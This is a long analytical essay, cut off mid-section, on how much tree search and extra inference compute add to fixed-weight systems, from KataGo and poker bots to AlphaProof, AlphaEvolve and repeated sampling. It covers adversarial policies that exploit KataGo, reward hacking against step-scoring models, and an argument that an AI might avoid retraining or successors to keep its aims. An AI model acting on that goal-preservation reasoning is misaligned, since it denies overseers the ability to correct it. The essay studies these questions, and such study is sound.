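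Poor evaluations hurt performance far more. Hamrick and colleagues tested a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and then picks the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even on the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying all five actions and choosing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the policy. The value function had learned mostly from positions that the policy reaches, so it was probably least reliable after actions that the policy rarely takes. This is the same problem as in the example with 20 alternatives. MCTS suffers less because the policy keeps most simulations away from actions it rarely takes.

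Search also couldn't make up for missing training. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman players on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the real simulator helped, most of all for players that had seen few mazes. But the scores levelled off well below those of a player trained on the new kind of maze, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that in many standard tasks it may be sensible not to search at all after training. Their Go result is an exception, and they warn that many popular test environments may not require much careful reasoning.

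### A blind spot that search doesn't remove

Go meets the theory's conditions about as well as any game, and search makes KataGo much stronger against ordinary opponents. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed a way to beat KataGo almost every time.

The adversary, a second program, trained only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of playing good Go in general. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

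The resulting strategy gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's own search stays at 600 simulations a move, and more simulations don't help.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
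| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations would take over an hour a move on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate at ten million comes from only 50 games, and its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 84%. Because the whole interval is above 50%, the adversary was very probably still the favourite.

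Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million simulations improved its results against the adversary by only about 460 Elo points, or roughly 40 per doubling. By comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 830 points from 50 times as much search, or nearly 150 per doubling, though they partly extrapolated that figure.

Shared errors probably explain the difference. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, it will make the same mistake in nearly every continuation that still contains the ring, so averaging thousands of these evaluations doesn't correct it. The search finds the danger only when it follows the right moves through to the capture.

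More than one network has this weakness. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 simulations a move. He also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether better training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, to see whether KataGo's usual type was to blame.

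All three programs resisted the original adversary well. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each one and measured the results with 65,536 simulations a move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The successful strategies were mostly new versions of the ring attack, with differences that a human player would find minor. Changing the type of network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never learn to judge positions that neither side would create.

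Search was a better defence against some attacks than others. One adversary won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds when the program used 512 simulations, but 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary still won 42% at 65,536 simulations, so a developer who tested only the first might wrongly conclude that a little more search had solved the problem.

### What this means for Elo ratings

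The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can reproduce these results, because the formula always predicts that the higher-rated player will win more often. At the time, the best human was rated about 3,850. If KataGo with 4,096 simulations is rated higher than that, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against it would imply a rating above 4,400, and the adversary would be expected to beat every human.

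A player can therefore gain hundreds of Elo points from search and still be highly exploitable. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, a perfect player would score at least 0.5 on average when the sides are equal. KataGo with 4,096 simulations scored 0.027 against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. With 10 million simulations, the best estimate of this lower bound is still 0.22.

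## Is a player with search really the same player, unretrained?

The phrase "capability without retraining" fits a program only if nothing it has stored changes while it plays. Pluribus met this condition, and so did AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero in their rating tournaments. Libratus did not, because it added to its blueprint overnight during its match against professionals. In three of these four programs, the developers also built the stored part with search in mind.

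| Program | Stored before play | Changed during the match or tournament | How search shaped the stored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Policy and value networks | Nothing | The networks learned from human games and from games played without search |
| AlphaGo Zero | One network | Nothing | The network learned to match the results of its own searches |
| Libratus | Blueprint | New replies to first-round bets, added overnight | The late rounds stayed coarse because search would replace them |
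| Pluribus | Blueprint | Nothing | The blueprint had to fit on the machine that would search during play |

Some methods go further than Libratus and change weights during use. One Hanabi method briefly retrains its policy for a single move, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for mathematical proofs, can train further on a hard problem while trying to solve it.

### What Libratus computed overnight

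In the first two betting rounds, Libratus rounded unfamiliar bets, so the professionals could look for sizes where the rounding hurt it. To close these gaps, a part of the program that Brown and Sandholm call the self-improver calculated replies overnight to the professionals' most common unfamiliar bets. By morning, it added to the blueprint the replies whose calculations had settled well enough. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the program then used these replies whenever an opponent chose the corresponding bet or one close to it.

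The self-improver used the players' bets only to decide where to compute. Its replies were approximate equilibrium strategies meant to work against anyone, and it did not try to learn the players' habits and exploit them. In the usual version of the calculation, the simulated opponent could choose between the new bet and a standard one, and so could make the new bet with some hands and not others. A second version left out the standard bet, in effect assuming that the opponent always bets the new size. Brown and Sandholm describe this version as riskier, and Libratus used its results only against a player who chose that size most of the time.

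The match lasted 20 days, so the professionals faced a slightly different program on the last day than on the first, and the result of 14.7 bb/100 is an average over those versions. The tests against Baby Tartanian8 don't have this problem, because Brown and Sandholm ran them before the match, with the search switched on or off. So the gain of about 7 bb/100 in those tests is better evidence for what search adds to a fixed blueprint.

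Among the programs that played professionals, Pluribus is the clearer example of a player that stayed the same. Brown and Sandholm state that it plays a fixed strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponents' tendencies. It updates its estimates of their cards during a hand but carries nothing over to the next hand. The program didn't change during its main match, which lasted 12 days according to Brown's slides.

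Even so, Brown and Sandholm designed the blueprint of Pluribus to be used with search, not to play alone. They chose its size so that the program, with a compressed copy of the blueprint in memory, could run on a machine with at most 128 gigabytes of memory. A finer blueprint would have played better by itself, but it would have needed more memory or slowed the search.

### Weights shaped by seven trillion simulations

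AlphaGo Zero's weights stayed fixed during its tournament, but search had shaped them throughout training. The network that scored 3,055 without search was trained on 29 million games. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, training used about 7 trillion simulations, enough for the program to play 350 million moves at five seconds each.

All this search in training could have made the 2,130-point gap smaller or larger. A network that imitates search plays better alone, which leaves less for search to add. But it also supplies better move probabilities and values, which make the search itself stronger. The two AlphaGo tournaments suggest that the second effect was larger. They rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,140 and 3,144, so their scales agree closely at that point. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating of the raw network rose by about 1,540 points, from 1,517 to 3,055, while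 the rating with search rose by about 2,040, so the gap grew by about 500. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so training on search doesn't explain all of the improvement.

A network can benefit from search without being trained with it. The 2016 AlphaGo took its move probabilities from a network that had only learned to predict human moves, and search still raised that network's rating by 1,373 points. DeepMind later trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. Silver and colleagues report that it predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but when both played with search, the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours of training. The best results therefore came from training the network with search.

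### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Comparing a program with and without search assumes that the version without search doesn't look ahead. That may be false, because a network can perform many steps of computation within a single evaluation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

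They chose tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. In a typical puzzle, a player gives up a piece, the opponent has to take it, and the player then mates on a different square. A network that only recognised familiar patterns might pick the sacrifice without computing anything about the mating square.

The network keeps a set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues used a technique called activation patching to test whether the network uses the information on a given square. They replaced that square's numbers with those from a different position and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right first move. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves of the best line would land. They also found a single internal connection that carries information between squares, and setting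 it to zero had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Correlational evidence also supported these findings.

These results cover one line of play in selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not know the exact algorithm and did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) studied the same network further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at each distance, and that it considers more than one line. How much it does so depends heavily on the position.

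Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network settles on a wrong move but still gives some probability to the right one. The paper repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead fails or something else outweighs it. It concludes that learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead.

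A longer tree search can overcome a bad preference, but a network has a fixed number of layers and can't spend longer on a hard position. This is a good reason to keep the term "raw network" for a player that evaluates the position once, even if some look-ahead happens inside that evaluation. The measured gap between the raw network and the player with search is then what explicit search adds to whatever the network already does internally.

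### Strong chess without search

Developers can also move the work of search into training. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16, a program that relies on search, evaluate the possible moves in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion move values. They trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict these values from the board alone. The largest had 270 million weights.

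The resulting players reached grandmaster level against humans and solved difficult puzzles without any search during play. Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation and conclude that a large transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The transformer still did not fully match Stockfish, and they suspect that closing the gap may take a better network design or better training, not just a larger network.

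*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) aims for the strongest possible play rather than imitating Stockfish. The paper shows its network, CF-240M, handling positions that seem to call for long calculation. In one, it finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. The defender has a fortress, a set-up that the opponent can't break down. In another, it finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played.

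The gap in strength between a network and the same network with search therefore depends on how much of the benefit of search the developers have already trained into the weights, and is not fixed for chess or Go. Ruoss and colleagues' players did not search during games, but Stockfish had searched in advance to produce all of their training values. The Generals.io program from 2026 reached a superhuman level with neither search during play nor a teacher that searched, so self-play alone can be enough in some games.

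### The argument from goal preservation

These cases matter for an argument about advanced AI systems that might try to become more capable while keeping their aims. It has five premises:

1. An agent has reason to preserve its aims, since a future version with different aims would work towards those instead.
2. Retraining the agent, or training a successor, may change the aims.
3. An agent that recognises this danger and can't prevent it therefore has reason to avoid both.
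4. Computing more with its existing weights makes the agent more capable.
5. Computing more with its existing weights leaves its aims as they are.

If all five hold, such an agent can become more capable without the risk that it is trying to avoid.

The legal scholar Peter Salib defends the part about retraining in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an AI considering a more capable successor would face the same problem people face when they build AI. (He speaks of an AI's fears and wishes, but says readers can take these as metaphors for how it would act.) He imagines an AI that people trained by rewarding it for making paper clips. It mostly bent metal during training and came to value the bending itself. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better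 by the original reward, but the first AI would see it as a rival for the metal.

Researchers have observed this kind of error, known as goal misgeneralization, in a simple game. A program earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

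Salib expects an AI to recognise the danger before it can build a better successor, and to be able to build one before it can ensure that the successor shares its aims. Until it could ensure that, it would choose not to build one. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite, that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. Salib accepts that this is a reason to self-improve but thinks the danger to the AI's aims will usually outweigh it. The balance could differ between agents. An agent with a simple aim that it can write down exactly might be able to check a successor more easily than an agent whose aims are spread across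 billions of weights could. The agent may also not get to choose, since developers decide when to train the next model.

Even if Salib is right about retraining, his predicted plateau doesn't follow if an agent can gain enough capability in other ways. He considers two that involve no training. The first is to make millions of exact copies. They would start with the same goals, but a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" refers to a different agent in each copy, so the copies would compete. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also tend to behave in ways none of their members intended. The second is to run on faster hardware. Salib calls this relatively limited and low-risk, although building the hardware could attract people's attention, and thinking at a very different speed might create new goals.

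Search is more like running a player on faster hardware than like copying it. A simulation in MCTS lasts a fraction of a second and leaves only numbers in a tree, so it can't become a rival. The game results strongly support the premise that more computation can make a system with fixed weights more capable, but it is harder to establish whether the system's aims stay the same.

A more capable agent may reach situations that never came up in its training. The program with the keys had presumably valued keys all along, but nobody could tell until the keys outnumbered the chests. Similarly, an agent with frozen weights might begin to pursue something unexpected once it could do more, because of aims in those weights that neither its developers nor the agent itself had known about.

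### Amplifying a policy

A second difficulty is that the search can optimize for a different goal from the policy it starts with. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed a closely related problem in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), which describes AlphaGo Zero as an example of a general scheme. A developer starts with a weak policy, calls it many times to reach better decisions than it could make in one step (amplification), and trains the policy to produce those decisions directly. Repeating this makes both the policy and the amplified system stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search is the amplification.

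The process tends towards a fixed point, where the policy already makes the decisions that amplification would produce, so the gap between the policy and the amplified system would be zero. AlphaGo Zero's gap was 2,130 points, so it was still far from that point, at least for searches as long as those in the tournament.

Christiano was interested in alignment, meaning that a system's aims match what people want. If amplification preserved alignment, developers could repeat the process and end up with a powerful, aligned system. He thought using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

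Suppose a delivery company trains a policy on the decisions of human dispatchers, who almost never send out a driver who has already worked the legal maximum. The policy gives sending out such a driver a probability of 1%. The company then adds a tree search with a value function that counts only the parcels delivered. With 1,600 simulations, the search would probably try sending the driver out, find that this delivers more parcels, and spend most of its remaining simulations on it. The policy's unchanged weights still reflect the dispatchers' caution, but the value function doesn't, so that caution no longer determines which drivers the company sends out.

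An agent that wanted to keep its aims would therefore have to know which part of it contained them. If they are in the policy, a search aimed at some other goal can override them even if no weights change. Christiano thought that letting a policy "think longer" might work better. The policy could break a question into parts and answer each one, or keep revising its own notes, so no separate goal would steer the process. But the policy's judgement must be good enough to improve its own answers, and the combined system must keep the aims of its parts. Salib's comparison with companies and governments is a reason to doubt that it always would.

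### Where a game program keeps its aim

Game programs avoid these difficulties because the rules of the game set their aim. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and in poker, the aim is to win chips. The policy and the value function are means to that aim, and search changes neither. If the value function is wrong, as KataGo's was about the ring of stones, the program plays badly, but its aim is still to win, and the mistake shows up in the final score.

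Retraining doesn't change this aim either. AlphaGo Zero adjusted its weights on 3.1 million batches of positions during its 40-day training run, and after every adjustment it was still playing to win, because the rules still scored its games. Libratus added to its blueprint at night and still played for chips the next day. The games therefore can't show that freezing the weights protects an agent's aims, since these programs' aims would have stayed the same even if their weights had changed.

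The agent in Salib's argument has no such rules. Its aims exist only in what it has learned, and a mistake in its value function would not show up as a lost game. Searching longer would only make the agent better at achieving whatever the value function rated highly.

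## Does explicit search carry over to tasks without fixed rules?

A search in Go can rely on rules that determine exactly what follows each move, a limited number of legal moves, a clear final result, and a network that can learn from millions of finished games how to value unfinished ones. Most tasks people give language models lack at least one of these.

| | Go | Writing software | Research | Negotiation |
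|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | The rules | Running the code, but not its future users | Often only the experiment itself | None |
| Limited actions | About 250 moves | Any text | Any experiment or argument | Any message, at any time |
| Clear final result | The score | Tests, which miss some faults | Sometimes disputed for years | Signed terms, whose worth shows later |
| Learnable value for half-finished work | Yes, from self-play | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |

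### Negotiating a lease

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a language model to negotiate the renewal of her lease. To search ahead, the model has to predict the landlord's reply to each possible message, because no rule determines it. A polite request would certainly save her $50 a month. A threat to move out would save her $300 a month if the landlord gave in, but otherwise she would have to move, which would cost her the equivalent of $400 a month.

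The program predicts that the landlord will give in to the threat 70% of the time. It therefore calculates the threat's expected value as 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 400 = $90 a month and ranks it above the polite request. If the true probability is 30%, the expected value is 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 400 = −$190 a month. Running a thousand more simulations with the same wrong prediction would still produce $90.

The other three conditions fail too. The program could word the threat in countless ways, offer a longer lease instead, or wait a week. A signed lease is a definite result, but a low rent with an expensive repairs clause may turn out to be a bad deal years later. Half-finished negotiations are also hard to judge. AlphaGo Zero had 29 million games to learn from, while the shopkeeper may renew a handful of leases in her life, with different landlords in different markets. She also can't take back a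 message and try another.

Writing software is closer to a game, because a program can run the code it writes, read the errors and undo a change. It still can't simulate how customers will use the product over the next two years.

A language model can learn to act as its own simulator if the rules are fixed. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports that language models still had trouble playing even noughts and crosses reliably. For that paper, DeepMind trained a model that tracks the board throughout a game and makes legal moves, then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate procedure runs the search and calls the model, while in internal search the model works through the possibilities in its own text. MuZero had already shown that a learned simulator can be good enough for Go. But in both cases developers could use the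 rules to generate as many exact training examples as they wanted, and nobody has a comparable supply of examples for a task such as predicting a landlord's reply.

### DeepSeek's attempt to search over text

Mathematics and programming problems with known answers avoid some of these difficulties, since a developer can at least check the result. DeepSeek tried MCTS on such problems without success while developing its reasoning model R1, and described the attempt in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

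The researchers prompted the model to mark off separate steps in its reasoning, which served as moves in the tree. A value model they had already trained guided MCTS towards answers. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found, and repeated the process. This is close to AlphaGo Zero's training loop.

The approach ran into trouble when DeepSeek scaled up the training. The first of two reasons it gives is the size of the search space. If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens at each point, a passage of only 72 tokens has 10^360 possible versions, about the same as the estimated number of possible Go games. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a line of reasoning that is better than similar ones but worse than others the search never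 tries.

The other reason is that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps. This model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. AlphaGo's progress had depended on a value function that kept improving, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that with text.

DeepSeek had similar problems with process reward models, which score each step of an answer. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps by hand. Training against a process reward model also led to reward hacking, where the language model learns to get high scores without reasoning better.

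The second reason seems more important. A policy can narrow a huge space of possible text, as it narrows the possible moves in Go, but the search still needs a way to tell which of the remaining lines is going well. The appendix gives no measurements for the MCTS attempt, so it's hard to judge how far it fell short or whether a better value model would have made it work.

DeepSeek states in its appendix that MCTS can improve answers during use when paired with a value model trained in advance, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remains unsolved. Others have kept trying to make MCTS useful in training. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, proposes it as a way around a bottleneck in training language models on problems with checkable answers.

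### AlphaProof and the proof checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof shows that tree search can work with text when a computer can check every step. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Lean keeps a list of what is known and what remains to be proved, which a user changes with short commands called tactics. Lean's checker accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid.

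AlphaProof's network, with 3 billion weights, reads the current list and does the same two jobs as AlphaGo Zero's. Its policy suggests tactics and its value function estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then uses nearly the same Q + U rule as AlphaGo Zero to choose which tactics to follow. It converts the estimated number of steps into

```
Q = γ^(steps left − 1)
```

where γ is slightly below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that finished the proof would have a Q of 1, and one that started a five-step proof would have 0.9^4, or about 0.66.

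This design avoids both of DeepSeek's difficulties. Tactics are strings of text with no fixed list to choose from, so the program samples a few at a time from the policy and samples more at positions the search visits often. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the program merges tactics that lead to the same position, which is hard to do with sentences that mean the same thing. The value function also has a definite target, because once the program has found a proof, it can count how many steps were left at each point.

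Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. AlphaProof's search then concentrates on the part that looks hardest and gives the whole goal that part's value. AlphaProof also never has to commit to a tactic before it has a complete proof. A Go program must move when its time runs out, but AlphaProof can return to any earlier position because Lean simulates the task perfectly and there is no opponent.

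Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The IMO set excludes geometry problems. A TPU minute is one minute of computation on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Average computation per problem | Weights | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
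|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | fixed | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | fixed | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | retrained on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | retrained on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Only the first two rows measure search with fixed weights. Searching 360 times as long solved another 10.5% of the IMO problems and 11.5% of the Putnam problems, or a little over one percentage point per doubling of search time.

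In the last two rows, AlphaProof used what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. For each hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove them, trains on its successes and returns to the original problem with updated weights.

Retraining solved problems that the 12-hour search had not, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computation. If each doubling of search had continued to add as much as before, a search with 1,000 times the computation would have gained about 12 points on the IMO problems and 13.5 on the Putnam problems, compared with 14.6 and 16.7 for retraining. The gains from search might well have levelled off before then, but the published table doesn't compare the two methods with equal computation.

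AlphaProof's best-known result also depended on retraining. At the 2024 IMO it solved three of the six problems, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

These results depended on extensive earlier training. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU days, as much compute as 160 problems take at the largest budget in the table. By the end, the network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't match even with vastly more search. Producing the training problems took another 100,000 TPU days, as a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones.

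Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is a correct translation of the original problem. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translating model got the statement right on its first attempt 60% of the time, so experts translated the 2024 competition problems by hand. Hubert and colleagues expect research mathematics to be harder still, because it involves building new concepts and judging which questions are interesting, neither of which Lean can check.

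### Evolving programs with fixed models

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs without changing any weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it starts with a few simple programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model to rewrite. A separate evaluator runs and scores the results, and the next round starts from the best-scoring programs.

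The Zarankiewicz problem shows why this suits some mathematical questions. The task is to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without creating a forbidden pattern. In a 3 × 3 grid, suppose that no two rows may both have ones in the same two columns. The best possible grid has six:

```
1 1 0
0 1 1
1 0 1
```

A computer can check this by comparing each pair of rows, and the score is the number of ones. For some larger grids, the maximum score is unknown, but a proposed grid is still easy to check. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a method modelled on AlphaEvolve to this problem. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve itself makes its discoveries entirely during use, with language models not trained on the target problem.

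AlphaEvolve also needs no learned value function for unfinished work, because every candidate is a complete program with its own score. A program that finds a grid with five ones can therefore be a step towards one that finds six. The collection of programs replaces the search tree, since it records which lines of development have scored well. The system is also designed to keep this collection varied, for instance by evolving separate groups of programs, because a search that keeps only the highest-scoring programs can get stuck.

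In much of the mathematical work, the evolving programs were themselves search procedures, written by the language model to find good constructions. A single call to the model could therefore start a long search by ordinary code that used little compute.

A person still has to define the task. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses the system to speed up a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. A programmer supplies the instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. The evaluator has to reject incorrect programs as well as reward fast ones, or the search could find code that is fast because it skips necessary work.

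It isn't clear how much the evolutionary procedure adds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods do about as well. If so, the language model and the evaluator account for much of the performance, and a developer could get similar results by generating many programs and keeping the best. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces an open-source alternative, notes that such systems also typically depend on very large proprietary models and a lot of computation.

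### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest kind of search with a language model is to ask it the same question many times and have a verifier pick an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p at 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 92% after 250.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how far repeated attempts raise coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

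Several attempts by a weak model could also be cheaper than one by a strong model. With the same supporting software, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80, while GPT-4o fixed 24% with one attempt at each, for $39. These are 2024 models and prices, but the comparison shows that repeated attempts can replace some training, much as search does in Hex.

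The software results depend on tests that show whether a fix is correct. Mathematical word problems have no such tests, so Bradley Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes, taking the most frequent answer and using a second model to score the answers. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 problems from the standard MATH set and compared 100 attempts with 10,000.

| Attempts per problem | At least one attempt right | Right answer chosen (best method) |
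|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

With a hundred times as many attempts, at least one was nearly certain to be right, but the program almost never got better at picking out the right answer. Voting can't pick out a right answer that appears in 1% of attempts if the same wrong answer appears in 20%. The scoring model could in principle have identified the right answer even when it was rare, but it failed to do so.

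Software tests can also be wrong. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems they checked. Accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, because it ends the search, while a wrong rejection usually just means that more attempts are needed.

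### A verifier that passes 5% of wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the program returns the first answer that passes. The chance that this answer is right is

```
p / ( p + 0.05 × (1 − p) )
```

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 50 wrong answers pass for every right one.

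Now suppose there are 100 problems. The model has a 50% chance of being right per attempt on half of them and a 1% chance on the rest. The program stops at the first answer that passes, or gives up when it reaches its limit. The last column shows the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers accepted.

| Limit on attempts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Net score |
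|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 56.0 | 43.9 | 12.1 |

The best limit is four attempts, even with unlimited computation. By then the program has answered most of the easy problems, and most of the answers the verifier accepts after that are wrong answers to hard ones. Without a limit, the program would still get only 56 right, so a stronger model that solved 60% in one attempt would beat it. With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts would give about 82 right answers and no wrong ones, and more attempts would keep helping.

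### Evidence from programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had several models attempt each task in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, at least 50 times. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of the accepted programs worked.

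Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed a faulty solution that also turned decimals into whole numbers. For some of the weaker models, the programs that passed were right less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts with the same tests could close the gap.

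Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for accepting wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The reason was the mix of easy and hard tasks, as in the example above. The best limit varied a lot between models, and was much higher for some when the penalty was low.

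These experiments cover short programs and models from 2024, so the specific limits don't carry over to newer models or longer tasks. But any verifier that accepts some wrong answers has a ceiling, and a better verifier raises it. Suppose the program in the 5% example adds a second check that also passes 5% of wrong answers but makes unrelated mistakes. Only 0.25% of wrong answers then pass both checks, and on the problems with a 1% success rate, the chance that an accepted answer is right rises from 17% to 80%. Running the first check again would add nothing because it would repeat the same mistakes, just as millions of extra simulations did little to correct KataGo's misjudgement of the ring.

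## How much do today's language models gain from more computation per task?

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token takes about one pass through its network. The simplest way to use more inference compute on a task is therefore to let the model write more before it answers. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), to write a long chain of thought first, in which the model can try an approach, check the result and start again. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, while OpenAI's gold-medal model for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. Systems built around today's models run for days or weeks.

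A model can also make many attempts at a problem in parallel, as when DeepSeek's model made 250 attempts at each software fault. A third way to use more compute is to run the model as an agent, which works in a loop with tools such as a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, runs its commands, returns the results and manages its memory. When the record of the work grows too long for the model to read at once, some harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

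These methods all differ from the tree search used in Go. MCTS eventually returns to moves it has rarely tried. In a chain of thought, the same network generates a step, evaluates it and determines whether to backtrack, so a bad evaluation may go uncorrected. But chain of thought doesn't need a list of legal moves, a simulator or a separate value function.

An agent can also write a conventional search program when the task allows one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Astra could run its own code while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra wrote search algorithms, including a maze solver, and models of the games.

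### Which comparisons count

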